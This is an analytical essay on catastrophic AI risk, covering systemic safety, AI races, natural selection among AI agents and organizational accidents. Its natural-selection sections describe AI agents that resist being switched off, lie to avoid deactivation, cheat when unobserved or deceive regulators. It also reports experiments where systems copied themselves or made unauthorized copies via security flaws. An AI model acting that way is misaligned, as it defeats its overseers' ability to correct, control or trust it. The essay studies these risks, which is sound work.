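The Pragmatic AI Safety posts gave the reasoning behind the sheet's question about diffuse effects. Hendrycks and Woodside's approach had three pillars. They argued that safety researchers should copy what works in ML, such as breaking a distant goal into small problems with measurable results, and should avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety. They also wanted researchers to take a sociotechnical view, because preventing a catastrophe also requires better incentives, protocols and safety culture.

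People who worked on AI safety often asked how a project would directly reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Woodside thought the question was well meant but ruled out too much. Smoking doesn't guarantee cancer, and a smoker's cancer may have another cause, but avoiding cigarettes is still clearly a good way to avoid cancer. They expected better incentives and a stronger safety culture to work similarly, by making many bad outcomes less likely even if no one could trace the effect on any one of them.

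The available evidence limits this comparison. Doctors could compare large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, but nobody will ever be able to compare many worlds in which AI did or did not end in catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge this and rely instead on factors that have helped in other high-risk industries. They also warn that research with only a remote link to existential risk may drift from its purpose, especially when the researchers never cared much about that purpose.

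Almost any technical project can also claim some diffuse benefit. In the fifth post, Hendrycks and Woodside compare a model that misjudges its own uncertainty to a chemical plant with badly calibrated dials. Operators learn to ignore the dials and then miss a real warning. A flaw in a model could plausibly weaken an organization this way, but someone can spend years improving the model's calibration without studying an operator. The argument gave technical researchers a reason to care about organizations while letting them continue their existing work.

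Hendrycks also used the posts for teaching. An exercise for his stream at *SERI MATS*, a training program for AI safety researchers, was to summarize the third and fourth posts. CAIS later put the argument into its textbook, AI Safety Book, where *Complex Systems for AI Safety* advises readers to look beneath surface-level problems for systemic factors they can influence.

### A third systemic-safety problem

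The guide and the fifth post both added a problem to the two that the 2021 problem list had placed under systemic safety. The new one was cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems better at cooperating with people and with one another. Both works rated each problem from one to three:

| Problem | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ML for better judgement by political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
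| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The fifth post gives cyberdefence only a 2 for importance because reckless actors who couldn't steal powerful AI systems might build their own. Better judgement would help people develop and deploy AI, but it would not solve any fundamental safety problem alone. However, the post gives forecasting a more structural role than the 2021 paper did. A developer may release a system too early because it wrongly believes that others are further along, and an accurate forecast would remove that reason to hurry.

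Cooperative AI comes closest to the carmakers' problem. Hendrycks and Woodside want it to help people and AI systems escape "poor equilibria", bad situations that are very hard to get out of. They point out that even if each superintelligent system were perfectly aligned with one person, the systems and their owners could still end up in a tragedy. This argument is fully structural because nobody in this scenario means harm and every system works as intended.

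The research they propose is narrower, and includes work on AI agents disposed to help strangers and return favours, and on systems that track agents' reputations. Such agents might matter a great deal once companies let AI bargain on their behalf, but they would do little about two human chief executives who each want to launch first. Hendrycks and Woodside also list objections to the idea, including that agents good at cooperating may be good at colluding.

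A reader questioned the top mark for neglect, noting that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers in 2020 alone on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The figure covers far more than cooperation, so cooperative AI may well have been neglected in the sense Hendrycks and Woodside meant. But it suggests that researchers had plenty of methods to build on.

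The category still covered the same kind of work after a third problem was added. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* gave the same three examples and defined systemic safety as "using ML to address broader governance risks".

### Objections from the forums

Some readers doubted the systems view itself. One disputed the posts' claim that breaking a complex system into parts is not enough to understand it, pointing out that epidemiologists successfully model nonlinear systems with statistics and repeated calculation. The same reader thought the posts' own long lists of factors were the kind of piecemeal analysis they warned against. This criticism of the lists seems right, because Hendrycks and Woodside say that the factors interact but offer no model of how.

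The critic also objected to Hendrycks and Woodside's advice to spread researchers across many problems, as an investor spreads money across many shares. Investors accept lower expected returns in exchange for less variance, the critic wrote, whereas safety researchers only want to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, and concentrating their efforts might do that best. The critic still favoured a varied portfolio on balance, because of what people would learn from it. Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that safety factors multiply, so neglecting one can undo the rest. Taken literally, the risk equation supports the opposite conclusion, because eliminating a single term would eliminate the risk. The two conflict because the posts multiply contributions to safety while the equation multiplies contributions to danger, and neither product is exact enough for a funder to use in dividing a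 budget.

A third reader asked why lessons from systems that people build and run should apply to an intelligence above the human level. The posts contain a partial answer, since they rely on patterns found across many kinds of complex system rather than on the peculiarities of rockets or power plants. But none of those industries had to manage a machine smarter than its operators, so the patterns they share are weak evidence about how to manage one. Hendrycks and Woodside partly concede this when they write that AI may move too fast for heavy reliance on human feedback, and that other AI systems may have to help with oversight.

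Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2021 problem list, later raised a related worry in *Complex Systems are Hard to Control*. He argued that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, so they create control problems that standard engineering methods do not address. Both worries are most serious at the level of the AI system. They matter less at the upper two levels as long as people decide how long to test a model and how much to spend on safety, because those decisions are much like the ones Boeing's managers faced.

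The third reader also observed that safety engineering improves by trial and error, whereas a misaligned superintelligence might not allow a second try. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that humanity must avoid even one existential failure. They propose building in safety early and studying near misses, which will work only if dangerous systems give smaller warnings first.

The same reader's most practical question was how any company could adopt a safety culture while Google competes with Facebook and the United States with China. A company that did would fall behind others that spent the money on capabilities, and it was unclear who would make every company comply. The 2022 papers suggest cheaper safety features and, where those still cost too much, regulation. They do not explain who would regulate companies in rival countries, or why a government that feared losing a race would enforce the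 rules on its own.

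## How can a race cause a catastrophe that no one wants?

The 2022 papers did not explain how a careful company or country could stay competitive with reckless rivals. In 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* made that difficulty one of its four categories, the AI race. In an AI race, competition pushes states or companies to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it. Nobody wants the outcome in the scenarios that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe. These include a military race, a corporate race, and a slower process in which competition selects whichever AI systems spread best.

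### Automated retaliation

Commanders have good reason to start using AI because modern sensors produce far more information than a staff can read. Once one side decides faster, its enemies must keep up, and the officer who checks each decision becomes the slowest part of the system. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside imagine generals reluctantly removing that officer. The generals would prefer that every country automate less, but they fear a surprise attack that would destroy their forces before anyone could respond.

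Suppose one country's automated weapons system mistakenly detects an attack and fires. The other side's system detects a real attack and retaliates, and the exchange may be over before anyone finds out how it began. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, which wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes. Share prices soon recovered, but a war could destroy cities permanently. In 1983, a Soviet officer who received a false missile warning had time to doubt it, and automated retaliation might remove that chance.

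Parts of this story already exist. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that would automatically detect and block cyberattacks and might later strike back with no human involved. In Libya in 2020, a drone probably hunted down retreating fighters without human oversight. Both cases suggest that militaries will delegate some uses of force, but neither comes close to automated nuclear retaliation, for which the overview gives only a hypothetical example.

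AI could also make war more likely even without a false alarm. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers will face less opposition at home. If attackers can conceal their identity in AI-assisted cyberattacks, they have less reason to fear retaliation, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country. Rapid changes in weaponry make it harder to judge who is stronger, so a state may start a war that it wrongly expects to win.

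Fear drives much of the race, so reassurance could help, though it is hard to provide. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to confirm that a person must approve a launch, because that may depend on a few lines of software that a government could change the day after they leave.

### A 10% chance of extinction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside illustrate the dilemma with a military leader who estimates that more autonomous weapons would bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while doing without them would bring a 99% chance of losing a war. They argue that a rational leader may accept the 10% chance of extinction. Whether accepting it is rational depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat, which they don't quantify.

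If the gamble removes the risk of defeat, and victory is valued at 1, defeat at 0 and extinction at −*E*, the gamble has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−*E*) = 0.9 − 0.1*E*. Refraining has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. The gamble has the higher expected value if *E* is below 8.9.

A leader who thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction has an *E* close to 0 and will gamble, while one who cares about everyone on Earth, including the enemy's population, should have an *E* far above 8.9 and refuse. The example therefore applies only to leaders with a fairly narrow view of what is at stake, though wartime leaders often have such a view.

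The decision also depends on the estimated chance of defeat, *p*, because the gamble is worth taking only when *E* is below 10*p* − 1. At *p* = 50%, that limit drops from 8.9 to 4, and at 10%, nobody who thinks extinction is worse than defeat would gamble. An accurate forecast could therefore stop a leader who has overestimated the chance of defeat.

The calculation also leaves out the rival, who can reason the same way. If two rivals each take an independent 10% risk of human extinction, the joint risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%. With five rivals, it is 41%.

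Only one of two rivals can win. Suppose they are evenly matched if they make the same choice, a side that refrains alone has its 1% chance of victory, and *E* is 3. If both refrain, each can expect 0.5. A side that gambles alone can expect about 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and leaves the other with about −0.29. If both gamble, each can expect 0.81 × 0.5 − 0.19 × 3, or about −0.17. As with the carmakers, each side does better by gambling whatever the other does, but both end up much worse off than if they had refrained, and here the possible outcomes include extinction.

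### Racing to the Precipice

Real competitors can choose how much risk to take, instead of facing a fixed 10%. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice mathematically. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

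Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But the team wins one race in *n*, and being less safe when it wins lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

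Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

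More teams and more enmity increase the danger here. A larger μ reduces it, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less. But if μ is large enough and teams know only their own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak compensates by dropping precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. The risk is therefore lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. This complicates the case for the forecasting tools in the 2021 problem list, which Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped would stop developers from rushing because they overestimated their rivals. Both effects could be real, since a forecast can reassure a developer who overestimated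 its rivals but alarm one who underestimated them.

The military leader's choice is also unusual by the model's standards. An *E* of 8.9 corresponds to an enmity of only about 0.1 on the model's scale. At that level, two teams that didn't know their capabilities would take full precautions as long as μ was at least 0.2. The leader gambles anyway because the only alternative is near-certain defeat, whereas a careful team in the model usually still has a fair chance of winning.

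Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes a single race with one winner and leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Its percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the actual risk from AI, but the model does show that teams can make a disaster likely even when they all regard it as the worst possible outcome, or tied for the worst.

### Companies that cut corners, and companies that automate

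The 2023 overview illustrates corporate races with real disasters. In the 1960s, Ford was losing American buyers to imports and planned to design and build a new car, the Pinto, in 25 months. Ford put the fuel tank near the rear bumper, where it could explode in a collision, and people burned to death. In 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and injuring up to half a million. The company had neglected maintenance and training as its profits fell.

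For AI, the overview relies more on what executives have said. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Within weeks, the company's chatbot had threatened users. One Microsoft executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Companies that began with safety in mind also came under pressure. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money. Some of its safety-focused staff left to found Anthropic, which also concluded that it needed to sell products.

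These cases support the claim that competition can erode safety, but they are weaker evidence that it can cause a catastrophe. Bhopal looks more like the result of a struggling business than of a race to be first. A jury held Ford liable, although too late to help the victims. Even the worst of these disasters was local, so society could learn from it and tighten its rules.

In the overview's other corporate scenario, companies automate to keep up with their competitors, which could cause harm even if every product were safe. A company that kept its human staff would be at a disadvantage, like a clothing maker that still used hand looms. Each firm therefore replaces workers, then managers, until business moves too fast for people to follow and firms have to automate even more. AI research might speed up in the same way. If developers ran 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at 100 times human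 speed, they might make decades of progress in a few months. People could then lose their skills, which Hendrycks and Mazeika feared in 2022 and the overview calls "enfeeblement". Because each step would save someone money, this might happen without any accident to alert people.

### Are races the most likely cause?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside think that if humanity suffers an existential catastrophe, the most likely reason will be that nobody managed to stop the AI race. They do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe from races or from any of the other three sources of risk.

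The best argument for the ranking is that a race makes so many other dangers worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- Many smaller disruptions add up until society collapses.
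- People gradually hand over control to AI systems that each do as they are told.

Rushing plausibly increases all five, because it leaves less time for research, negotiation and adjustment. Anthropic's history also suggests that races are hard to escape through good intentions alone.

But that argument only supports calling races an important contributor, not the most likely cause. If a rushed company releases an AI system that seizes power, rogue AI is as much a cause of the catastrophe as the race. Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned in 2022 against singling out one root cause. The overview also says that terrible accidents happen without competition, and includes Chernobyl among its examples. The ranking is more convincing as advice about where intervention would help most, because slowing a race would give people more time to deal with every other danger.

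### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition could also change what AI systems are like. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will shape them, and the overview borrows heavily from this paper. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- Variation: individuals differ. There will be many AI agents, with different goals and abilities.
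- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers build new models from old ones and imitate their rivals.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. People copy the agents that do well and abandon the rest.

None of these conditions involves genes. Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, for example. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

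He then argues that selection usually favours selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. If one business agent is told never to break the law and another is told not to get caught, the second has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more, and other firms will copy it. Likewise, an agent that a company can't switch off without disrupting its business will outlast one that is easy to remove. An agent that only seems useful will spread as easily as a useful one if buyers can't tell them apart.

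People limit their selfishness because they often need each other's help later. Hendrycks expects this restraint to fail once AI systems deal mainly with one another and humans have little to offer them. He considers natural selection certain once the three conditions hold, but its intensity uncertain, since that depends on how quickly agents change, how many kinds there are and how fiercely their owners compete.

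His definition of selfishness is broad enough to cover both an AI that takes over someone's job without knowing what a human is and one that lies to avoid deactivation. Evidence for the first kind of selfishness is easy to find, but it doesn't show that the second will follow.

### Breeding or blind selection?

Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. Dog breeding meets them all, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders let some dogs reproduce more than others. Yet breeders who wanted meek and obedient dogs got them, partly by killing the ones that attacked people. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, tends to produce selfish creatures, but AI developers choose which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild.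 Developers also borrow ideas from each other and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas evolution in nature mostly proceeds by small changes passed from parent to offspring.

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix. He thinks developers have much less choice than they appear to, because competition limits which agents they can select. If unselfish agents reduce a company's sales, another company will sell selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can favour safety, and point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer over the decades. Airlines know that passengers want safe flights. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

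Both sides use aviation as an example, so it is less decisive than it seems. Boudry and Friederich give regulation and liability part of the credit for its safety. Hendrycks cites US aviation regulation as a model for AI, noting a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over 20 years. Both sides therefore agree that competition under strict rules can be safe, and Hendrycks worries mostly about competition without them. Aviation also differs from AI because a plane crash is impossible to hide and kills the airline's own customers, while an AI agent that deceives a regulator harms other people and goes undetected if it is good at deception.

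Invented numbers can show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose half of all business agents are honest, the other half cheat when nobody is watching, and firms make 10% more copies of the cheats than of the honest agents in each generation. After 25 generations, 92% of agents will be cheats. If developers also catch and delete a fifth of the cheats in each generation, the cheats' share falls to 4%. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so they don't determine the outcome. It depends on whether developers catch and delete more than about 9% of the cheats in each generation, and on whether all developers try.

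Clever agents might learn to hide their selfishness from the people selecting them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. That is a fair reply to the evolutionary argument, but it is not very reassuring, because a flaw in training could make an agent selfish in the first place. They concede this, and add that a catastrophe would be no better if something other than natural selection caused it.

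In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI may be approaching the second kind. Developers breed AI for intelligence, which affects who is in charge, unlike the traits farmers bred animals for, such as milk or fur. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and modify it.

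In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers also bred dogs and crops, and that chess programs became superhuman without becoming harder to control. The farming comparison is reasonable, but the chess comparison is weak because, as Boudry and Friederich had already pointed out, chess programs have no awareness of what they are or how people trained them, and companies have strong incentives to build agents with that awareness.

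Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or made unauthorized copies by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledged that these abilities did not evolve, but argued that systems with them could start to evolve outside human control.

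Boudry also expects some AI systems to escape eventually. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without either winning for good. The comparison assumes that defenders will have time to adapt and well-behaved AI to help them. Both sides of the debate want to prevent AI systems from reproducing in the wild, and they mainly disagree about how soon it could happen.

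### From shared rules to threatened sabotage

The 2023 overview proposes changing competitors' situation through safety regulation that binds every company and international agreements that bind states, ideally with verification and enforcement. It also recommends that nuclear powers promise that a human will always decide whether to launch, which would interrupt the chain of events in a flash war. Eventually, governments might need to take control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

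In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a joint project would cut the number of teams to one. But it would also concentrate a great deal of power, and the overview's chapter on malicious use warns that governments could use AI to entrench themselves, so the project would need unusually strong checks on whoever ran it.

Others reject restraint because they think the wrong side would then win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several examples. OpenAI has argued that certain regulations, such as rules on using copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances against China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world would be at stake.

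Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this outlook with nearly the same values as the carmakers' game, including 3 for each side if neither races and 4 for a side that races alone. They object that these values ignore most of the danger. If the risks of racing alone took more than one point off its value, that value would fall below 3, and a state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. They grant that racing may make sense for a state that is certain its rival will race, but they doubt that anyone can be that certain, and a state that races makes its rival more likely to race.

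Hendrycks later proposed an approach that requires much less trust. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a name that alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival approaching a dangerous lead in AI could sabotage the rival's project, for example with a cyberattack. If every major power knew that its own projects were vulnerable, none would gain much by rushing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are analysing a situation that may soon exist, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

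The military leader's calculation shows when such a threat would work. Let *q* be the chance that the rival sabotages the project in time, and assume that sabotage leaves the leader as badly off as restraint would have, with an additional loss *C* from the wasted effort. The gamble is then worth taking only if (1 − *q*)(0.89 − 0.1*E*) exceeds *qC*. With *E* = 3 and a 90% chance of sabotage, a loss of 0.07 is enough to deter the leader. If the chance is 50%, the loss must be about 0.59, more than half the difference between victory and defeat.

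Sabotage must therefore be very reliable, and this is where the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to happen before a project is finished, based on what spies believe about it. A state might hide its project, or its rival might attack a harmless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among their catastrophic risks, and accept only that carefully designed deterrence might "perhaps" help. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had also warned that victims of stealthy cyberattacks may retaliate against the wrong country, a risk that also applies to attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage also would not stop two companies in the same country from cutting their safety tests to launch first.

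### Racing in 2025 and 2026

Some developers' safety rules let them change their requirements in response to a rival's actions. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger if someone else was already creating it.

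Both companies keep their safeguards but reserve the right to loosen them if a competitor operates without similar ones. These clauses show that both expected competition to put pressure on their commitments, though they aren't evidence that either has lowered a safeguard. The conditions OpenAI attached would limit the damage. Still, if several companies adopt such clauses, one reckless developer could give all the others a reason to loosen their safeguards.

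The United States and China took some steps towards coordination in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help in the first minutes of a false alarm if people still have time to use it. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is close to what the overview had recommended for nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

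## How can an organization's failings cause an AI catastrophe?

A badly managed company could cause an AI catastrophe even if every AI race ended. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats this danger as a separate category, organizational risk, which covers catastrophic accidents caused by how people manage the organizations that build and run AI. Such accidents can happen even if nobody intends harm and the AI has no goals of its own. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had no AI catastrophe to study, so they argue mostly from accidents involving nuclear plants, a spacecraft and a weapons laboratory.

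### Normal accidents

During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators did not notice that a critical valve was closed because a maintenance tag covered the indicator lights for the emergency feedwater valves. The plant's designers would not have thought of a tag as a hazard.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who called such accidents normal, thought two properties made them inevitable. One is complexity, meaning that parts of the system affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in the physics department rarely stops the history department from teaching. Dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled,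 so their managers face a dilemma. Complexity means staff need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but tight coupling leaves so little time that they need a drill to follow.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside think AI is harder to manage than a nuclear reactor because even its builders don't understand its inner workings. Excellent results can also hide serious flaws. KataGo, a program that normally plays the board game Go far better than people, lost consistently to amateurs who knew of a previously unnoticed weakness.

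AI researchers have already had a small accident of the kind Perrow described. In 2019, a team at OpenAI was training a language model to write uplifting text, with people's ratings as the reward. A mistake during a code clean-up reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to seek the worst ratings and produced hate-filled and sexually explicit text overnight. The team's paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explains that a reversed reward would usually have led to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty for straying from natural English, and the two reversals together kept the text fluent.

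The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can pull to stop production. With it, any of the people rating the text could have halted the run. Nobody outside OpenAI was harmed, and a training run is fairly loosely coupled, because someone who is awake and has permission can stop it. Coupling is much tighter when a model acts on live computer systems, or when someone steals it and the developer can't recall the copies.

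### Can good management prevent disasters?

Scholars of high-reliability organizations thought Perrow was too pessimistic. On the aircraft carriers they observed, crews avoided the dilemma he described by changing who had authority as conditions changed. Officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who saw a danger on deck could stop a landing.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* borrows from both schools. It accepts that accidents are inevitable but holds that organizations with a strong safety culture can avoid catastrophes, so it recommends that companies stop small accidents from growing into large ones. Perrow would probably have replied that accidents in tightly coupled systems grow too fast to be stopped. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

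The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned it into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and someone had to drive onto the runway with flashing lights to stop them. Since the alarm was a safety measure, the case shows how an extra safeguard can add a new way to fail.

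Both theories are difficult to test. Researchers chose high-reliability organizations for their good records, so the studies can't show how many equally careful organizations had disasters. No number of safe years can disprove Perrow's theory, because the accident may not have happened yet.

The two views are more compatible than they sound. Suppose ten companies each have a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one accident in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If better management cuts each company's yearly chance to 0.1%, the total falls to about 10%. This fits both Perrow's claim that the risk accumulates and his critics' claim that management makes an enormous difference. The total depends on how far management can lower the yearly figure. AI companies are at a disadvantage here because they may replace their best models every few months, whereas a carrier's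 crew practises for years on much the same equipment.

### Layered defences

The psychologist James Reason compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. For AI, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggest layers such as safety culture, anomaly detection, information security, transparency and red teaming, in which people look for ways to make a system fail.

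Suppose a company has three safety layers and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a round of budget cuts, disables all three 5% of the time. All three then fail together 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, of the time, 51 times as often. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only lower this rate to 5.0%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 2.6%.

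An auditor who tests one layer at a time could easily miss this. Even if each layer's 10% failure rate includes the shared cause, the joint failure rate is still about 5.0%. The auditor would find that each of the three layers works 90% of the time, multiply their failure rates, and get 0.1%, which is 50 times too low.

Safety culture probably doesn't belong among the layers, because it is the most likely shared cause of their failures. Managers who see safety as a nuisance will hire fewer red-teamers, tolerate ignored alarms and put off security work at the same time. The overview contains an example of poor safety culture undermining a technical safeguard. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, said the US Air Force kept the unlock codes for its long-range missiles set to eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force has denied.

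### Challenger, Chernobyl and the question of pressure

The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside use the disaster to show that catastrophes happen even when competitive pressure is low, since the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then.

The official inquiry does not support that phrase. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the accident, found "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, objected to launching in the cold. According to the commission, Thiokol's managers overruled them "in order to accommodate a major customer".

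Diane Vaughan, a sociologist whose book on the Challenger launch decision the overview cites, disputed a different part of the official account. She thought the commission's account of production pressure, broken rules and cover-up implied that managers had knowingly risked lives. She concluded that the accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct".

Vaughan's explanation centres on the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers tried to fix a problem with the seals by adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". When engineers warned about the cold before the last flight, they lacked the data to persuade managers who had seen every earlier flight return.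 PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government site about patient safety, notes that Vaughan also found information trapped in separate, secretive parts of the organization.

Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, however, lists production pressure, scarcity and competition for funds among the causes Vaughan identified. The overview is wrong about Challenger, then, unless "competitive pressure" means only a race against the Soviet Union. Vaughan's account still supports the category well, because it describes conscientious people drifting into disaster without anyone deciding to take a reckless risk, a problem that dismissing a few bad managers would not have fixed. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after engineers had grown used to foam breaking off and striking the craft.

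Chernobyl fits the claim better. The plant belonged to the Soviet state, which had no commercial competitors, and the reactor exploded during a safety test run by a poorly prepared night shift. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group first put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 it revised its account to stress the reactor's design and the Soviet authorities' failure to act on earlier warnings. The day shift had expected to run the test, but a grid controller in Kyiv needed the electricity and delayed it by several hours. The plant was therefore under some pressure to produce, but that pressure didn't come from a competitor, and the authorities had already tolerated a dangerous design for years.

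The overview's weakest example is the 1979 accident in Sverdlovsk, where a Soviet laboratory released anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside say that the laboratory faced no significant competitive pressure. Poor maintenance caused the leak, but the laboratory was a military facility that produced anthrax for weapons, and the Soviet Union had those weapons because of its rivalry with the West.

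### What companies should do

Most of the remedies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* come from industries with more experience of danger, such as finance, medicine and nuclear power:

- A chief risk officer would review decisions to train a model or expand its use, so that the chief executive could not decide alone.
- An internal audit team would check the company's risk management and report directly to the board.
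- Developers would have to give positive evidence of safety before training begins. They would predict the new model's abilities and show that their plans for monitoring, deployment and security were sound.
- External red teams would look for hazards, and the company would release models in stages so that it could fix failures before they spread.
- Response plans would settle in advance who handles an incident and how they communicate about it.
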